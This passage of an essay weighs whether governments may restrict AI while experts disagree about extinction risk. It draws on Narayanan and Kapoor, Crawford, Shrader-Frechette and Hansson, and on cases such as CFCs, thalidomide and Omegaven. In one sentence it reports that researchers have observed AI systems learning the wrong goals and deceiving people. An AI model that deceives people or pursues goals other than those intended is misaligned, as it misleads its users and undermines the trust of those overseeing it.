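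A forecaster's record cannot settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never answers below 1%. The second would report a one in a million danger as one in a hundred. But under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. A group could therefore exaggerate rare disasters for decades without anyone being able to tell from its scores.

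This is a strong argument against treating 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the true probability is low, since the sceptics' numbers are guesses too. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that forecasters may underestimate the risk, but leave this possibility aside because the people asking for restrictions bear the burden of evidence. One of their readers asked how, given this uncertainty, they could be confident in their own claim that restricting AI was likely to increase the risk of extinction. One can sometimes tell whether a policy will raise or lower a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but their claim about restrictions is also a contested forecast.

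In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor turn the principle into advice for governments. They recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whoever is right about AI. Examples include protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents, and funding defences against attacks that use AI. They oppose licence requirements for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

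They also want governments to promote competition, partly through open-weight models, because they think it is dangerous for a few companies to control AI. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend going ahead cautiously. But people who fear such a system can reasonably reject the belief that AI is a normal technology, just as Narayanan and Kapoor reject the belief that it may cause extinction. Their principle protects developers from restrictions based on a disputed fear, but it doesn't similarly protect the rest of the world when others accept a risk because of a disputed reassurance.

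Their later work leaves more room for precaution. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but say it needs a stronger justification when it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also argue that restricting the best models would help for at most a few months, because others would soon catch up. They would rather have laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against a biological attack whether or not the attacker had used AI. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the "normal technology" framework was correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Many AI-risk specialists expect such a discontinuity, so much of the disagreement is about what will happen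 rather than what governments may do.

### Would this standard have blocked earlier precautions?

Some restrictions based on disputed fears have been mistakes. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages, because it feared criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. Courts and later officials removed most of these restrictions, and online banking came to depend on the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example, which supports their argument well.

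The ozone layer is a harder case for people who think a government should never restrict an activity while reasonable people disagree about its danger. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that CFCs, gases used in spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Manufacturers disputed this, and nobody had yet observed the damage. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Under a rule against acting during reasonable disagreement, it would have had to wait.

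Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Molina and Rowland had a model based on well-understood chemistry, and that nobody has a comparable model for AI. They could also say that past cases supported the people who doubted Kehoe's reassurances about leaded petrol, because everyone knew that large amounts of lead were poisonous. These are good replies, but they change the standard from whether reasonable people disagree to whether the warning has some basis in experience or tested theory. AI-risk specialists might partly meet the second standard, because researchers have observed AI systems learning the wrong goals and deceiving people.

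Thalidomide suggests another way to justify a precaution. This tranquilliser harmed about 10,000 infants in Europe whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. Jason Crawford's essay *Who regulates the regulators?* (The Roots of Progress) recounts how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept it off the American market. The FDA didn't need to persuade everyone that thalidomide was dangerous, because the law already required companies to show that a new drug was safe. People who disagreed about a particular drug could still agree that someone should test it before pregnant women took it.

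A government could justify some AI rules in the same way. People who put the chance of extinction at 0.01% and those who put it at 20% could both support independent tests before a company releases a powerful system, because the tests would also catch ordinary dangers. They probably wouldn't both support an indefinite ban, which makes sense only if the risk is fairly high.

### People nobody asked

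AI-risk specialists can reply that if a system might kill people who never agreed to its construction, building it already imposes a risk on them and isn't a private matter. The state may restrict one person's freedom to protect others, as it does when police stop drunk drivers before they hit anyone.

But the police can cite crash records that show how dangerous drunk drivers are. Someone who believed that a neighbour's wireless router would kill everyone on the street couldn't have it removed just by calling it an imposition. Calling a risk an imposition requires some evidence of danger, though less than proof. For AI, the argument about consent therefore still depends on whether the specialists' evidence is good enough.

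Restrictions can also harm people without their consent. Crawford describes Omegaven, a nutritional fluid that helps prevent liver disease in infants who can't digest food normally. It took fourteen years to win FDA approval despite dramatic early results, and he quotes an estimate that hundreds to thousands of babies died in the meantime. If AI speeds up medical research, slowing it down may cause similar deaths on a larger scale.

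Shrader-Frechette would answer that harming people is worse than failing to help them. But a government that bans a treatment does more than fail to help, because it stops others from helping. A better answer is that doctors had good evidence that Omegaven worked, whereas the cures people expect from AI are mostly still forecasts. Anyone who wants governments to disregard speculative fears about AI should be equally strict about speculative hopes. A government might also be able to limit the most powerful general systems without limiting medical research tools, though the two may be hard to separate.

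People would also give different answers if someone did ask them. Suppose that unrestricted AI would reduce everyone's chance of dying from illness this year by a tenth, but would add a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone:

| Person | Chance of dying from illness | Reduction thanks to AI | Added risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill patient | 5% | 0.5 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
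| Healthy child | 0.01% | 0.001 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |

The patient would gain five times as much as they risked, while the child would gain only a hundredth of what they risked. The patient might still refuse for the sake of a grandchild. No AI policy, whether it permits development or restricts it, could win the consent of everyone it affects. Hansson's test of a fair system is more practical than unanimous consent, but people will disagree about what is fair to the patient and to the child, and some public body has to decide.

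### Crawford's worry about review bodies

Crawford doubts that a body set up to approve AI systems would weigh both sides. He argues that people blame regulators when something they approved goes wrong, but don't blame them for delaying something useful or thank them for approving it. In the early 1980s, FDA reviewers were ready to approve a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Their supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

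Crawford thinks nuclear regulators had the same incentives. Under the rule that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", they judged what was reasonable partly by what operators could afford. If a new design made reactors cheaper, regulators could cite the savings to demand more safety measures, so nuclear power could never become much cheaper than its competitors. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he warns that an agency that demanded proof of safety from AI companies could stall progress for decades. *Radical Optionality* also compares calls to regulate AI in advance to the overregulation of nuclear energy, which arguably deprived the world of a great deal of cheap, clean power.

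The nuclear evidence is less clear than Crawford's account of incentives suggests. He acknowledges that the reasons for rising construction costs are controversial. He also acknowledges that other countries and the US Navy follow the same rule on radiation, some of them with more reasonable results. The rule therefore can't fully explain the rising costs. Crawford also supports some precautions. In a comment to his readers, he credits the containment building and other engineering with preventing deaths at Three Mile Island, and says he wants effective safety engineering for AI too.

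Crawford thinks officials are too cautious, while Shrader-Frechette's examples suggest they are too slow to protect people. Both may be right, because they describe agencies with different defaults. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so an official who does nothing causes false positives. Contaminated feed stayed on Michigan's farms until someone acted, so officials who did nothing caused false negatives. In both cases, waiting was the easiest course for officials. A legislature that creates a review body for AI is therefore also choosing which mistakes will be more common.

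The legislature could reduce the bias toward refusal without removing the review. Under a 1938 law, a drug was approved automatically if the FDA didn't respond within 60 days. A deadline like this would be reckless for a system that might cause a catastrophe, but it might suit a minor update to a system that had already passed its tests. The legislature could also make reviewers publish an estimate of what the public would lose with each month of delay, so that they had to defend their refusals as well as their approvals.

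Crawford prefers to make companies liable for harm. When employers became liable for injuries in the early twentieth century, they made their factories safer, and injury rates eventually fell by around 90%. But the threat of paying damages does little to prevent the catastrophes that AI-risk specialists fear most, as Wiener explains in his account of underdeterrence. Approval has limits too. Carpenter and Ezell warn in *An FDA for AI?* that a simple version of drug regulation would fit the most advanced AI badly. One likely difficulty is that a drug trial endangers a few hundred or a few thousand volunteers, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might endanger everyone while its developers were still testing it.

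### When most people already want AI slowed

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so a government that slowed it down would be overriding AI companies and a minority of citizens, not the public. It would still owe that minority a reason, because Narayanan and Kapoor's principle protects people from majorities as well as from experts, and a majority can be wrong. If most voters wanted to ban GM food because they thought it was poisonous, the ban wouldn't override the public either, but it would be unfair to farmers.

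By contrast, a government that let companies build more powerful AI systems as fast as they liked would be overriding the public, much like one that licensed a reactor against the wishes of the people nearby. It might be right to do so, but under Hansson's rule it would have to show people that the danger was small enough, or the benefits to them large enough, to make the arrangement fair. Saying only that the specialists hadn't proved their case would not meet that requirement.

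An indefinite ban on more powerful AI would also override the public, because most people want to slow AI, not stop it. The government would take future benefits away from people willing to accept some risk for them, because of a probability estimate that many informed people reject. Specialists who want such a ban need better evidence than they would for mandatory testing, or for a slowdown that most voters already support.
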